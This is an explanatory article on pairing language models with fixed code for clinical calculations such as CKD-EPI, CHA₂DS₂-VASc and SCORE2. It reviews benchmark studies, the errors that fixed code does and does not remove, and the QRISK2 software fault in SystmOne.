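# Language model agents that leave clinical calculation to fixed code

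## How the language model and the program share the work

A clinical calculator is a published formula or scoring rule that turns patient data into a number or a category, such as an estimate of kidney function or a stroke risk. Doctors usually open one on a website, most often MDCalc, and type in values from the patient's record. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can do the whole task itself when given the record and a question. In an extract-and-compute system, the language model extracts the inputs from the record, and an ordinary program computes the result.

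That program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. The output can still be wrong, since a program with a wrong coefficient gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Equations, point scores and regression models

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the most used test set for medical calculation, includes 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, of which 36 are equations and 19 are rule-based scores. The equations need 1 to 7 inputs, and the scores need 3 to 31.

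Clinical equations apply a fixed formula to measured values. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, for example, uses the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. ToolUniverse, a Harvard laboratory's library of software tools for AI agents, implements it in a few lines of code. The code divides the creatinine by 0.9 mg/dL for a man or 0.7 for a woman, raises the ratio to a fixed power (−1.2 if the ratio is above one), and multiplies the result by 142 and by 0.9938 for every year of age. For women, it also multiplies by 1.012.

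CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a simpler calculation, adds up points to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for an earlier stroke and an age of 75 or more. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure and no other risk factors scores 4. The ToolUniverse code adds a recommendation for anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) to any score of 2 or more.

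A regression model is also an equation, but its coefficients come from a statistical fit to the outcomes of many patients. EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying from heart surgery, multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds up the products and applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), to the sum x. The ToolUniverse code for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke uses a related form, 1 − S^exp(x − m), where m is the average of x in the patient group and S is the share of people at that average who stay free of both for ten years. For white men, S is 0.9144 and m is 61.18. A small error in x can change the result considerably. A white man with an average x has a risk of 8.6%, but overstating x by 0.5, less than 1% of the sum, raises the calculated risk to 13.7%.

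### An answer in free text

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of a number, and picks one. When a model without tools gets a question about kidney function, it typically writes down a formula, fills in values and writes a result in this same way, without using a calculating routine to do the multiplication.

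Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, divides the task into three parts: extracting the values, recalling the formula and doing the arithmetic. A failure in any of them makes the final answer wrong. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, add that a model working in free text combines all three in a single step, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part failed.

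A language model's answer can also vary between runs on the same case. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) ran freely downloadable models five times on the same cases, with the models set to always pick the most probable next token. Agreement between the runs ranged from 78.5% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. They attributed the differences to how servers batch requests.

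The usual word for a language model's mistakes is hallucination, which Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, gloss as "confident but incorrect outputs". In clinical calculation it covers an invented input, a misremembered formula and a wrong sum, and all of them turn up in tests:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, recorded a finding as absent although the note did not mention it about once in every 45 cases, according to Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*.
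- HAS-BLED, a score for bleeding risk, gives a point for high blood pressure only if the systolic value exceeds 160. The models that Roeschl and colleagues tested on reports from a German heart centre often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled.
- The same team recomputed each model's EuroSCORE II result from the components that the model itself had reported. For five of six models the two agreed in at most 15.8% of patients. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, where the sum is a handful of small whole numbers, they agreed in more than 97% for every model.

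Handing the sum to a program does away with the wrong sum, while an invented input passes straight into the program.

### Where the idea comes from

Running medical rules as code is much older than language models. The first version of Arden Syntax, a programming language for hospital alerts and reminders, dates from April 1992, according to the current edition of the standard, HL7's *Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (2023). HL7 is the standards body that maintains the language. Each Arden module holds the logic for one decision and runs when something happens in the hospital's computer system. For example, a new potassium result can trigger a warning if the patient takes the heart drug digoxin. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*, a position paper, lists Asbru, GLIF and PROforma among the languages for whole treatment guidelines that followed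 from the late 1990s.

Clinical rule languages such as Arden Syntax need structured data. An Arden module fetches a blood pressure through a query in curly braces, and each hospital has to write that query for its own database. Implementers have complained about this "curly braces problem" for decades, and the query doesn't help when the value is in the text of a discharge letter.

The other half of the idea came from work on arithmetic. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, observed that language models often break a problem into the right steps but make mistakes when carrying them out. They had the model write the steps as a program, which a Python interpreter then ran. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed much the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* in the same month, and both papers were formally published in 2023. On eight sets of mathematical word problems and financial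 questions, Program of Thoughts beat chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons and calculates in text, by about 12% on average.

Medical systems then combined language models with fixed code. Some, such as OpenMedCalc, gave the models ready-made calculators. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to treatment guidelines. In its system, MedDEx, a language model reads the record, code follows the guideline, and the model writes up the plan.

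### From the note to the result

An extract-and-compute system must first choose which calculator to run. The calculator is often named in the question. If it isn't, the model picks one from a list. ToolUniverse offers ten clinical calculators under fixed names, and a request for any other name returns an error along with the valid names.

Each calculator has a typed form that lists its fields and the kind of value and units each one accepts. Zhong and colleagues count 328 required fields across the 55 calculators of MedCalc-Bench. Filling in the form is the extraction step, and it requires interpreting the note. A note may contain creatinine values from several admissions, or it may mention only a cholesterol drug and leave the reader to infer the high cholesterol. Roeschl and colleagues send the model a separate query for each component of a score, with instructions written by experts.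 One instruction is to infer diabetes from the latest HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, if the letter does not mention the diagnosis. Vera Zúñiga has the model copy out the shortest passage that supports each value. Code then searches the note for that exact passage and sets the value to unknown if the passage is missing.

The code then checks the inputs, converting units and rejecting impossible values. The ToolUniverse calculator for MELD-Na, a liver score, returns an error for a sodium level outside 50 to 250 mmol/L. According to a comment in the code, this check was added because an earlier version accepted a sodium of 134,000 and reported a moderate risk of death. The kidney equation accepts a creatinine above 20 mg/dL but returns a warning to check the units, because the number for the same measurement is about 88 times larger in µmol/L.

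Missing values are harder, and systems handle them differently. MedCalc-Bench treats an input that the note does not mention as absent or normal. ToolUniverse assumes the patient is male if the sex is missing and adds a remark saying so, but it scores a missing entry for heart failure as zero without a remark. Vera Zúñiga's system keeps "unknown" separate from "absent" and uses code to work out which scores are still possible. For example, in the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 mean moderate risk. Suppose a patient has 2 points on record and is missing the result for troponin, a blood marker worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate, and the system prompts the doctor for the result. If the patient has 0 points on record, the system does not request the result because it cannot change the risk category.

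Then the code runs. With a few details left out, Zhong and colleagues write these last stages as

z = Extract(note, question, form)

y = Execute(program, z)

The language model appears only in the first line. The program usually returns more than the number y. ToolUniverse returns the score, a one-line interpretation and the components, so that a doctor can check where the total came from. Its output also includes adjustments to the inputs, such as when the MELD-Na formula raises a sodium of 118 to 125 before using it. In MedDEx, the language model writes the final text but may choose only among the treatments that the rules have not excluded.

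### Who sets the order, and who writes the code

In a pipeline, such as the system of Roeschl and colleagues, the steps run in an order that a programmer fixed in advance. An agent is a language model that decides which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. Vera Zúñiga built a pipeline and an agent around the same six calculators. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, received the note and the list of inputs, and at every turn it could question a simulated doctor, run the calculator or answer.

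An agent with good code can still answer too soon. When the simulated doctor was sometimes wrong or vague, the agent chose a category in 2.7% of cases before the facts determined it. The pipeline never did, because its code gives no answer until only one category remains. But with a reliable doctor, the agent was just as accurate as the pipeline (99.6% against 99.4%), so a fixed order is useful more for predictability than for accuracy.

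People can write the calculators by hand and test each one before using it for a patient. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues used such a library of 22 calculators, which covers 440 of the 1,100 cases in the corrected "Verified" version of MedCalc-Bench and abstains on the other 660.

In the comparison condition, the language model writes a new program for each case. It receives the note, the formula and the inputs, and writes a short Python program. A restricted interpreter, which contains no medical code, runs the program for at most five seconds. This method works for any calculator, but the model has to translate the formula into code again for every patient. Two patients with the same question may therefore get different programs, even though each program is deterministic once written.

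Zhong and colleagues have GPT-5.5 write the code only once per calculator, from a description of the rule that the system has found on the web. The system tries the program on eight solved examples, returns any failures to GPT-5.5 for up to four rounds of repair, and stores the result for reuse. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then handles the extraction for each patient. The team acknowledges that eight random examples may miss a branch of a complicated rule.

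### One patient worked through

One of their test cases concerns an 87-year-old man who is 163 cm tall and weighs 48 kg, with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The question asks for his creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine in a minute, by the Cockcroft-Gault equation of 1976. Drug labels still rely on this equation for dosing:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for a woman

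Creatinine comes from muscle, so including body fat in the weight term inflates the result. For heavier patients, many versions of the calculator replace the actual weight with an "ideal" weight derived from height. For a man, this is 50 kg plus 2.3 kg for every inch above 60 inches.

| Step | Model or code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the note and fill in the form | Language model | male, 87 years, 163 cm, 48 kg, 1.4 mg/dL |
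| Ideal weight: 50 + 2.3 × (163 / 2.54 − 60) | Code | 59.6 kg |
| Compare actual and ideal weight | Code | 48 is less than 59.6, so use 48 kg |
| (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) | Code | 2,544 / 100.8 = 25.2 mL/min |

The model handles only the first row. If it answered in free text, it would have to produce every row, including the decision about the weight.

The choice of weight matters more than the arithmetic. With the ideal weight, the man's clearance would be 31.3 mL/min. Vera Zúñiga uses 30 mL/min as a boundary between dosing categories, so the choice of weight alone would change his category. In MedCalc-Bench, the choice depends on body-mass index, but Ocampo Osorio and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on which weight belongs in the equation. They describe two programs that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for a 61 kg woman, both of which ran without error. When the prompt included the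 formula and the inputs, the program used her ideal weight of 52.8 kg and returned 40.96 mL/min, against a reference value of 40.97. Without them, the program used her actual weight and returned 46.81 mL/min.

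## Which errors fixed code removes and which it leaves

A program can run without error and still return the wrong number, as the second of the two Qwen2.5-7B programs did. Getting a correct answer normally requires choosing the right calculator, giving it the right inputs, calculating correctly and reporting the result accurately. Fixed code mainly improves the last two steps.

### The chance of a correct result

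*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) also splits a medical score into extraction and calculation. Its example is LACE, a score for the risk of returning to hospital. The patient stayed four days (4 points), came in as an emergency (3 points), had a comorbidity score of 2 (2 points) and made two emergency visits (2 points), for a total of 11.

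With the choice of calculator in front and the report at the end, four things have to go right:

- C: the calculator suits the question and the patient.
- X: every input is right.
- F: the calculation returns what the current published rule gives for those inputs.
- R: the final answer reports that result faithfully.

The chance that all four are right is

P(all right) = P(C) × P(X | C) × P(F | C, X) × P(R | C, X, F)

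The bar means "given", so P(X | C) is the chance that every input is right when the calculator is right. The formula holds whether or not the errors are related. Suppose the four chances are 0.98, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.70. A perfect calculation step would raise the product to 0.87, the most that better code could achieve.

A program is deterministic, so P(F) becomes the share of patients whose inputs are handled by correct parts of the code. R is certain if the program prints the answer itself, but not if a language model rewrites it.

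Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) came close to changing F alone in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*. Eleven language models read short invented patient notes, extracted the risk factors, estimated SCORE2 (a European score for ten-year cardiovascular risk) from memory, and assigned one of three risk categories. For the 20 notes where SCORE2 applied, the team also entered each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet with the published coefficients. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with a panel of cardiologists ranged from 0.15 to 0.61 without the spreadsheet and from 0.85 to 0.90 with it. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, close to the best model's result. The models had extracted nearly every input correctly, so most of their errors came in the later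 steps. Depending on the model, the assigned category matched the model's own SCORE2 estimate in only 37.5% to 85.7% of answers.

Those notes were only 100 to 200 words long and gave the inputs plainly. On the longer notes of MedCalc-Bench, the other factors matter more. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge how often each step was right when all the earlier ones were. The calculation step was right 76.5% of the time when the tested model did the arithmetic in text, and 97.8% when it wrote Python code for an interpreter to run. The share of cases with every step right rose from 53.1% to 64.7%. Even a flawless calculation step would have raised that share to only about 66% (64.7% divided by 97.8%).

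Giving the model the formula made a larger difference. It raised the share of cases with a correct formula step from 46.5% to 92.7%, and the share correct at every step from 25.6% to 64.7%. The team's error counts for another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, show the effect of each kind of help separately, though one answer can contain several errors.

| Help given to the model | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors | Wrong values extracted | Clinical meaning misread |
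|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 757 | 426 | 301 | 305 |
| Code execution only | 776 | 91 | 416 | 318 |
| Formula only | 211 | 318 | 213 | 238 |
| Both | 170 | 74 | 237 | 223 |

Code execution alone did not correct misremembered formulas, because the model wrote the wrong formula in Python. Supplying the formula also reduced extraction errors, probably because the formula lists the values to extract. A calculator library supplies the formula and does the arithmetic, but its results still depend on the values the model extracts.

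The final answer can be right even when a step is wrong, because two errors can cancel or a rounding rule can hide one. The product of the step accuracies is therefore a lower limit on final-answer accuracy. GPT-4o scored 62.7% when Wang and colleagues checked only its final answers and 43.6% when they required every step to be right, although part of that gap comes from a stricter rounding rule.

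### Removed, left and added

| Failure | With fixed code | Factor | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misremembered formula | Removed | F | The program contains the formula |
| Arithmetic slip | Removed | F | The program does the sum |
| Different answers to the same inputs | Removed | F | The program is deterministic |
| Total that does not follow from its own components | Removed | F | The program adds up the components it reports |
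| Wrong value or admission date | Left | X | Creatinine from an earlier stay |
| Missed negation | Left | X | "No history of stroke" read as a stroke |
| Wrong unit | Left | X | Range checks catch only the gross cases |
| Wrong calculator | Left | C | CKD-EPI where the drug label calls for Cockcroft-Gault |
| Patient outside the population the score was built for | Left | C | SCORE2 for a patient with earlier heart disease |
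| Bug that repeats for every patient | Added | F | One steroid mistaken for another |
| Missing data silently read as "absent" | Added | X | A yes/no field without an "unknown" option |
| Outdated formula | Added | F | A score that a newer guideline has replaced |
| Unwarranted trust in a precise number | Added | None | Arises in the reader, after the answer |

A language model can also assume that a missing finding is absent, or recall an old formula. In fixed code, such an error applies to every patient until someone changes the program.

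SCORE2 is meant for people without established cardiovascular disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease or inherited high cholesterol, but the equation returns a percentage for anyone whose blood pressure and cholesterol are entered. In tests by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash applied it in 15% of the cases that called for an exception, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld it in 55% of the cases where it was suitable. A programmer can add an eligibility check, but the model also has to extract the diagnoses that the check needs.

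A program for converting steroid doses in the study by Zhong and colleagues checks the drug's name for "cortisone" before it checks for "hydrocortisone", which contains the same letters. It therefore treats hydrocortisone as cortisone and converts 162.935 mg to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, 19% below the reference value of 6.03 mg. The result will be too low for every patient on oral hydrocortisone.

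Missing data are harder to notice because nothing in the output looks odd. In a point score, counting a missing finding as zero can only lower the total. In Vera Zúñiga's test on 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, treating missing inputs as normal reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 91.2% and put 8.5% of the patients in a risk category that was too low, so nearly all the additional errors made patients seem safer than they were. In a further test with perfect extraction, accuracy was 96.4% when the notes left out a tenth of the inputs and 82.4% when they left out half.

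Formulas also go out of date. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues flagged 16 of the 55 MedCalc-Bench formulas for their version, use or coefficients, including four that a current guideline had replaced. According to *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines*, the 2024 European guideline replaces CHA₂DS₂-VASc with CHA₂DS₂-VA, which drops the point for female sex. A 68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and no other risk factors has 2 points on the old score, and the ToolUniverse code recommends anticoagulants. She has 1 point on the new score, for which the European guideline only suggests considering them. The code therefore gives stronger advice than the guideline, even though it adds up her points correctly.

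### How extraction errors add up

Extraction accuracy sounds better per input than per patient. The system of Zhong and colleagues extracted 97.47% of inputs correctly, and the calculators in their test need about six inputs each (328 fields across 55 calculators). If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be

0.9747⁶ ≈ 0.86

About 14% of cases, or 157 of the 1,100 in the test, would have at least one of their six inputs wrong. At the same error rate per input, a score with 31 inputs, the longest in MedCalc-Bench, would have every input right only 45% of the time. To get all six inputs right in 99% of cases, a system would need 99.8% accuracy on each.

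The actual count was lower. The team traced 80 wrong answers to extraction, which leaves 1,020 cases, or about 93%, without a reported extraction error. This is higher than 86% for two reasons.

Errors can cluster in the same cases, which leaves more cases free of them. In 100 cases with six inputs each, an error rate of 2.53% produces about 15 wrong inputs. This leaves 85 cases free of errors if each wrong input falls in a different case, and 92 or 93 if they come in pairs. Clustering is likely because some notes and scores are harder than others, and a system that reads the wrong admission will take several laboratory values from it at once. In the Chinese team's results, extraction errors were concentrated in scores that need clinical judgment, such as the Wells score for blood clots in the lung and the Charlson index of other illnesses. Laboratory formulas, whose inputs are usually explicit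 numbers, did much better.

The other reason is that the team looked for extraction errors only among its 146 wrong answers. A case with a wrong input but a right answer is not in the count of 80, so 93% is an upper limit on the share of cases in which every input was right. For example, the HEART score gives 2 points for three or more risk factors, so a patient with four gets the same score if the system misses one.

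The same count gives a rough version of the product formula. Extraction did not cause a wrong answer in 1,020 of 1,100 cases (92.7%), and the program then gave the right answer in 954 of those 1,020 (93.5%). Multiplying the two rates gives 86.7%, the system's final-answer accuracy. Flawless programs would have raised accuracy to 92.7%, and any further gain would have required better extraction from the notes.

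### When one wrong input changes the treatment

A wrong score matters to the patient only if it changes what the doctor does. A 68-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure has a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score of 2, with one point for age and one for blood pressure. If the model misses the high blood pressure, the program returns a score of 1. The 2024 European guideline strongly recommends anticoagulants from 2 points but only suggests considering them at 1, according to *Timing of stroke risk reassessment in atrial fibrillation patients*. The missed diagnosis could therefore leave him without a drug that prevents strokes.

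A 78-year-old man with high blood pressure, diabetes and vascular disease has 5 points. The same omission lowers his score to 4, but the recommendation does not change.

| Patient | True score | Score without high blood pressure | European recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 68 | 2 | 1 | Changes from "recommend" to "consider" |
| Man, 78 | 5 | 4 | Stays at "recommend" |

Neither man gets a point for sex, so each man's score is the same under the old and new European versions. The 2023 American guideline also sets the threshold at 2 for men, but at 3 for women, according to *CHA2DS2-VASc score and prior oral anticoagulant use on endovascular treatment*.

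Final-answer accuracy counts harmless and harmful errors as equally wrong. One wrong answer in the study by Zhong and colleagues was harmless. The model did not infer high cholesterol from a patient's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, so the program returned a HEART score of 4 instead of 5, but both scores mean moderate risk.

An answer marked correct can also contain a harmful error. MedCalc-Bench accepts decimal answers within 5% of the reference value, so an answer of 30.5 mL/min passes when the true creatinine clearance is 29.5. The two values fall on different sides of the 30 mL/min boundary that Vera Zúñiga uses for dosing.

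### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Repeatability makes a system easier to check. If a calculator gives a wrong result, a programmer can reproduce it, find the faulty line and rerun the case after the repair. But fixed code guarantees repeatability only for the step from inputs to result. If the language model extracts different inputs from the same note on two occasions, the program will return two different answers.

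Repeatability also removes a warning sign. When a language model gives three different answers to one question, the user knows that something is wrong. The steroid program gives the same wrong dose every time, so repeating the run does not reveal the error. A test has to compare the dose with one worked out independently.

The record of inputs and components also helps reviewers find and correct errors. In the HEART case, a reviewer could see that the program received "no" for high cholesterol, notice atorvastatin in the note and correct the entry. In a free-text answer, the written components may not be the ones that produced the total, as happened with EuroSCORE II. But the record lists only what the system used, so a reviewer would have to return to the note to find a second creatinine value that the model overlooked. A supporting quotation proves only that the words appear in the note,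 and they may come from last year's admission.

Reviewers may not look that closely. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey was about generative AI at work, not clinical calculators, so it is only indirect evidence. But the clearance of "25.24 mL/min" in the earlier example looks more certain than it is, because it depends on which weight goes into the equation.

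A British case that involved no language model shows how long a repeatable error can last. QRISK2 estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and family doctors use it when deciding whether to offer statins. The software company TPP built it into SystmOne, its patient record system, where the calculator could take its inputs from the diagnosis codes on file. Some codes were missing, and TPP had mistranslated others between two coding systems, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). TPP identified the fault in April 2016. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that scores might have been wrong since 2009. Scores were unaffected when doctors had cleared the form and typed in the values themselves.

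The fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, but TPP said most of the differences were small and only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold. The medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), also considered the overall risk low. Once TPP had corrected the codes, it could recalculate everyone's score and give each practice a list of patients to review. Each list started with people not on statins whose score rose from below 20% to 20% or higher after the correction.

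## Experiments that compare unaided models with models given calculators

The most direct way to measure what a calculator adds is to give the same model the same cases with and without one. An early experiment of this kind grew out of Stanford's perioperative clinic, which cares for patients around the time of surgery. The researchers say in the blog post *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?* that they wanted to find out whether AI, like a doctor, would do better with a calculator.

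### OpenMedCalc, retrieval and a code interpreter

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) first tested ChatGPT (the November 2023 version of GPT-4) by itself. They gave it 48 calculation tasks, from liver transplant scores to stroke risk, and it was wrong in about a third of 212 trials.

MDCalc has forms for people to fill in, which a language model can't easily use. The team therefore wrote OpenMedCalc, a free set of calculators that a model can call over the internet. In 10,000 further trials, they tested models without help and with three kinds of help:

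- Retrieval-augmented generation looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The model may get the right formula this way, but it still does the arithmetic itself.
- A code interpreter runs Python code that the model writes. The arithmetic is exact, but the model has to remember the formula.
- An OpenMedCalc calculator contains the formula and does the arithmetic. The model supplies the inputs.

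The calculators reduced errors the most, both for GPT models and for LLaMa, Meta's freely downloadable family.

| Models | Wrong answers without help | Wrong answers with OpenMedCalc | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa | 88% | 16% | 5.5-fold |
| GPT | 64% | 4.8% | 13-fold |

This fits the breakdown of errors by step, because with either retrieval or the interpreter, the model must still do a step that the calculator would do for it. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues later tested model-written code and also found that hand-written calculators were more accurate wherever both methods gave an answer.

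When both families used the same calculators, the LLaMa models were still wrong more than three times as often as the GPT models. The calculators are deterministic, so the gap must come from what the models did before and after the calculation.

The 13-fold reduction is less reliable than the 4.8%, because it depends on how often the models were wrong without help. ChatGPT was wrong in only a third of the first trials, while the unaided GPT models were wrong in almost two thirds of the later ones. Changing the prompt alone can greatly change an unaided score. When Zhong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MedCalc-Bench Verified, it answered 14.0% of questions correctly with a direct question and 62.7% when they added one worked example. A study that uses the direct question as its baseline will report a much larger benefit from calculators than one that includes the example.

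Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedCalc-Pro* that the OpenMedCalc questions name the calculator and that each case needs only one. A doctor might instead ask which tools would help to decide on anticoagulants, leaving the model to work out that it needs both a stroke score and a bleeding score. The OpenMedCalc results therefore provide little evidence about errors in choosing a calculator.

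The same limitation applies to RiskQA, a set of 350 questions that *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used to test a much larger collection of more than 2,000 calculators. According to Ahn, its system answered 87.7% correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4. The gain is again large, but the questions also give a lot of help.

### A chatbot that has to ask for missing values

Doctors don't always type in every value at once. For *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) wrote test conversations in which the user often leaves out something the calculator needs. Their chatbot, built at the University of Michigan, runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The team wrote its eleven calculators in Python to match the ten most popular entries on MDCalc (one entry covers both body mass index and body surface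 area).

For each message, the software finds the description of the most relevant calculator. It sends this to GPT-4o along with the conversation so far, a list of the calculators and step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o asks the user for any missing values. When it has them, it names a calculator and its inputs, and the Python function runs. GPT-4o then writes the reply, with asterisks around the calculator's output so the user can tell it apart from the model's own words.

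The team sent 50 messages in full sentences to the chatbot and to GPT-4o alone, then repeated the requests in medical shorthand, such as "pt" for patient and "HTN" for hypertension. They ran each conversation five times and graded every reply by hand against a reply they had written in advance.

| | GPT-4o alone | Chatbot with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences: correct replies | 61.6% | 86.4% |
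| Full sentences: wrong calculation results | 16.8% | 0% |
| Shorthand: correct replies | 62.0% | 79.2% |
| Shorthand: wrong calculation results | 18.0% | 2.4% |

(The abstract gives 61.8% instead of 61.6%.)

With full sentences, the chatbot never returned a wrong calculation result, but 13.6% of its replies were still graded wrong because of mistakes in the conversation. In 4.0% of replies, it failed to offer the user an optional input, and in 3.6% it asked for an optional input as if it were required. Three other mistakes each occurred in 2.0% of replies: it stopped asking before it had everything it needed, assumed a required value without asking, or did not check which of several calculators the user meant.

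Assuming a required value is more serious than the other mistakes because the invented input goes straight into the calculation. Kumar and colleagues list this mistake separately from wrong calculation results, so the 0% does not include it. GPT-4o alone assumed a value in 2.4% of replies, so the calculators barely reduced this mistake.

The wrong results in the shorthand conversation also came from incorrect inputs. All of them were scores on the Wells criteria for blood clots in the lung. GPT-4o filled in some fields incorrectly, so the function added up the wrong points.

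The calculators also do not account for the whole improvement. With full sentences, the share of correct replies rose by 24.8 percentage points. Eliminating wrong calculation results contributed 16.8 of those points, and fewer mistakes in the conversation contributed the other 8. The chatbot had an advantage in conversation because it had detailed instructions and a description of each calculator's inputs, which GPT-4o lacked. An experiment that isolated the calculators' effect would have given GPT-4o the same instructions and descriptions and withheld only the functions.

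The descriptions had an even larger effect when the user asked about the calculators themselves. On technical questions, such as which software version a calculator has, the chatbot was right every time. GPT-4o alone was right 21.0% of the time, but it had no way to look up a version number.

The chatbot cost 3.6 cents per message, compared with 1.5 cents for GPT-4o alone, because every message carried the extra instructions and descriptions. But it was faster, taking 4.8 seconds when it answered in full sentences, compared with 7.7 seconds for GPT-4o alone. It wrote about a quarter as much text because it didn't have to write out the calculation.

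Kumar and colleagues concluded that such a chatbot would not be accurate enough for clinical use. They also doubt that the design can support many more calculators without changes, because OpenAI advises developers to give a model no more than 20 tools and MDCalc has over 200 calculators.

### SCORE2 with and without a spreadsheet

Ferreira Santos and colleagues recomputed SCORE2 afterwards in a spreadsheet, using the values their eleven models had extracted, rather than giving the models a calculator. The full study used 30 notes, each in Portuguese and English, so every model answered 60 times. Twenty notes described patients for whom SCORE2 is suitable. The other ten described patients whom the European guideline assigns directly to a risk category, for example because they already have heart disease.

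The team measured extraction with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the reported risk factors that are right) with recall R (the share of the risk factors in the note that the model reported):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

On twelve standard items, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, all eleven models scored between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and language made almost no difference. They scored lower, from 0.58 to 0.82, on "risk modifiers" such as obesity or a family history of early heart disease. SCORE2 does not use these modifiers, and the scores for them are rough because some appeared in only one or two notes.

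For the final risk category, the team used quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and punishes large errors more than small ones. With the categories numbered 1 (low to moderate), 2 (high) and 3 (very high), an answer of i where the panel of cardiologists chose j has a penalty of (i − j)². An answer one category off has a penalty of 1, and an answer two categories off has a penalty of 4. Then

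κ = 1 − (total penalty observed / total penalty expected by chance)

Suppose the panel puts 5 of 20 patients in category 1, 10 in category 2 and 5 in category 3, and a model uses each category as often as the panel does. Assigning the model's answers to patients at random would give an expected penalty of 20. If the model places four patients one category off, the penalty is 4 and kappa is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. If it places four patients two categories off, the penalty is 16 and kappa is 0.20, although the model places 16 of the 20 patients correctly in both cases.

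| Who assigned the category | Notes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the best model | All 30 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model | All 30 | 0.40 |
| Eight clinicians, pooled | All 30, in Portuguese | 0.52 |
| The eleven models | 20 suitable for SCORE2 | 0.15 to 0.61 |
| Spreadsheet with the models' extracted values | 20 suitable for SCORE2 | 0.85 to 0.90 |

GPT-4o chose the right category in 67% of its answers, and none of its errors was two categories off. Three quarters of its errors put the patient in too low a category. Ten of the eleven models erred more often in that direction, which could leave a patient without preventive treatment. The accuracy figures slightly understate GPT-5's performance, because the team counted as wrong four answers in which it declined to choose a category. Declining was reasonable because the note left out whether the patient smoked, and SCORE2 cannot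 be computed without that input.

Extraction alone was not enough because the models' own SCORE2 estimates were off by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on average. For people aged 50 to 69, the guideline's "high" category runs only from 5% to just under 10%, so errors of that size can easily put a patient in the wrong category. The spreadsheet removed these errors, and kappa rose by between 0.29 (GPT-4o) and 0.72 (GPT-5 Nano).

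After the recalculation, six of the eleven models had a kappa of exactly 0.90. If their extraction errors had been unrelated, their kappas would probably have varied more. The remaining disagreement may come from the same one or two notes, where the models all misread an input or the panel's judgment differed from the formula.

The design limits what the recalculation can prove. The team added it after the main analysis and applied it only to the 20 notes for which SCORE2 was suitable, so they did not test the spreadsheet on patients who should not have been scored. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.90 runs from 0.70 to 1.00. The improvement is less doubtful, because it appeared in all eleven models.

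A more basic problem is that the models worked from memory. The prompt left out the SCORE2 coefficients and category boundaries because the team wanted to test recall. The spreadsheet therefore supplied the formula and the boundaries as well as the arithmetic, and the study cannot separate their effects. The formula may account for much of the gain. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* reports that supplying the formula alone raised one model's accuracy on MedCalc-Bench from 51.9% to 81.5%. Testing the models with the SCORE2 formula in the prompt, but no spreadsheet, would have shown how much it contributed here.

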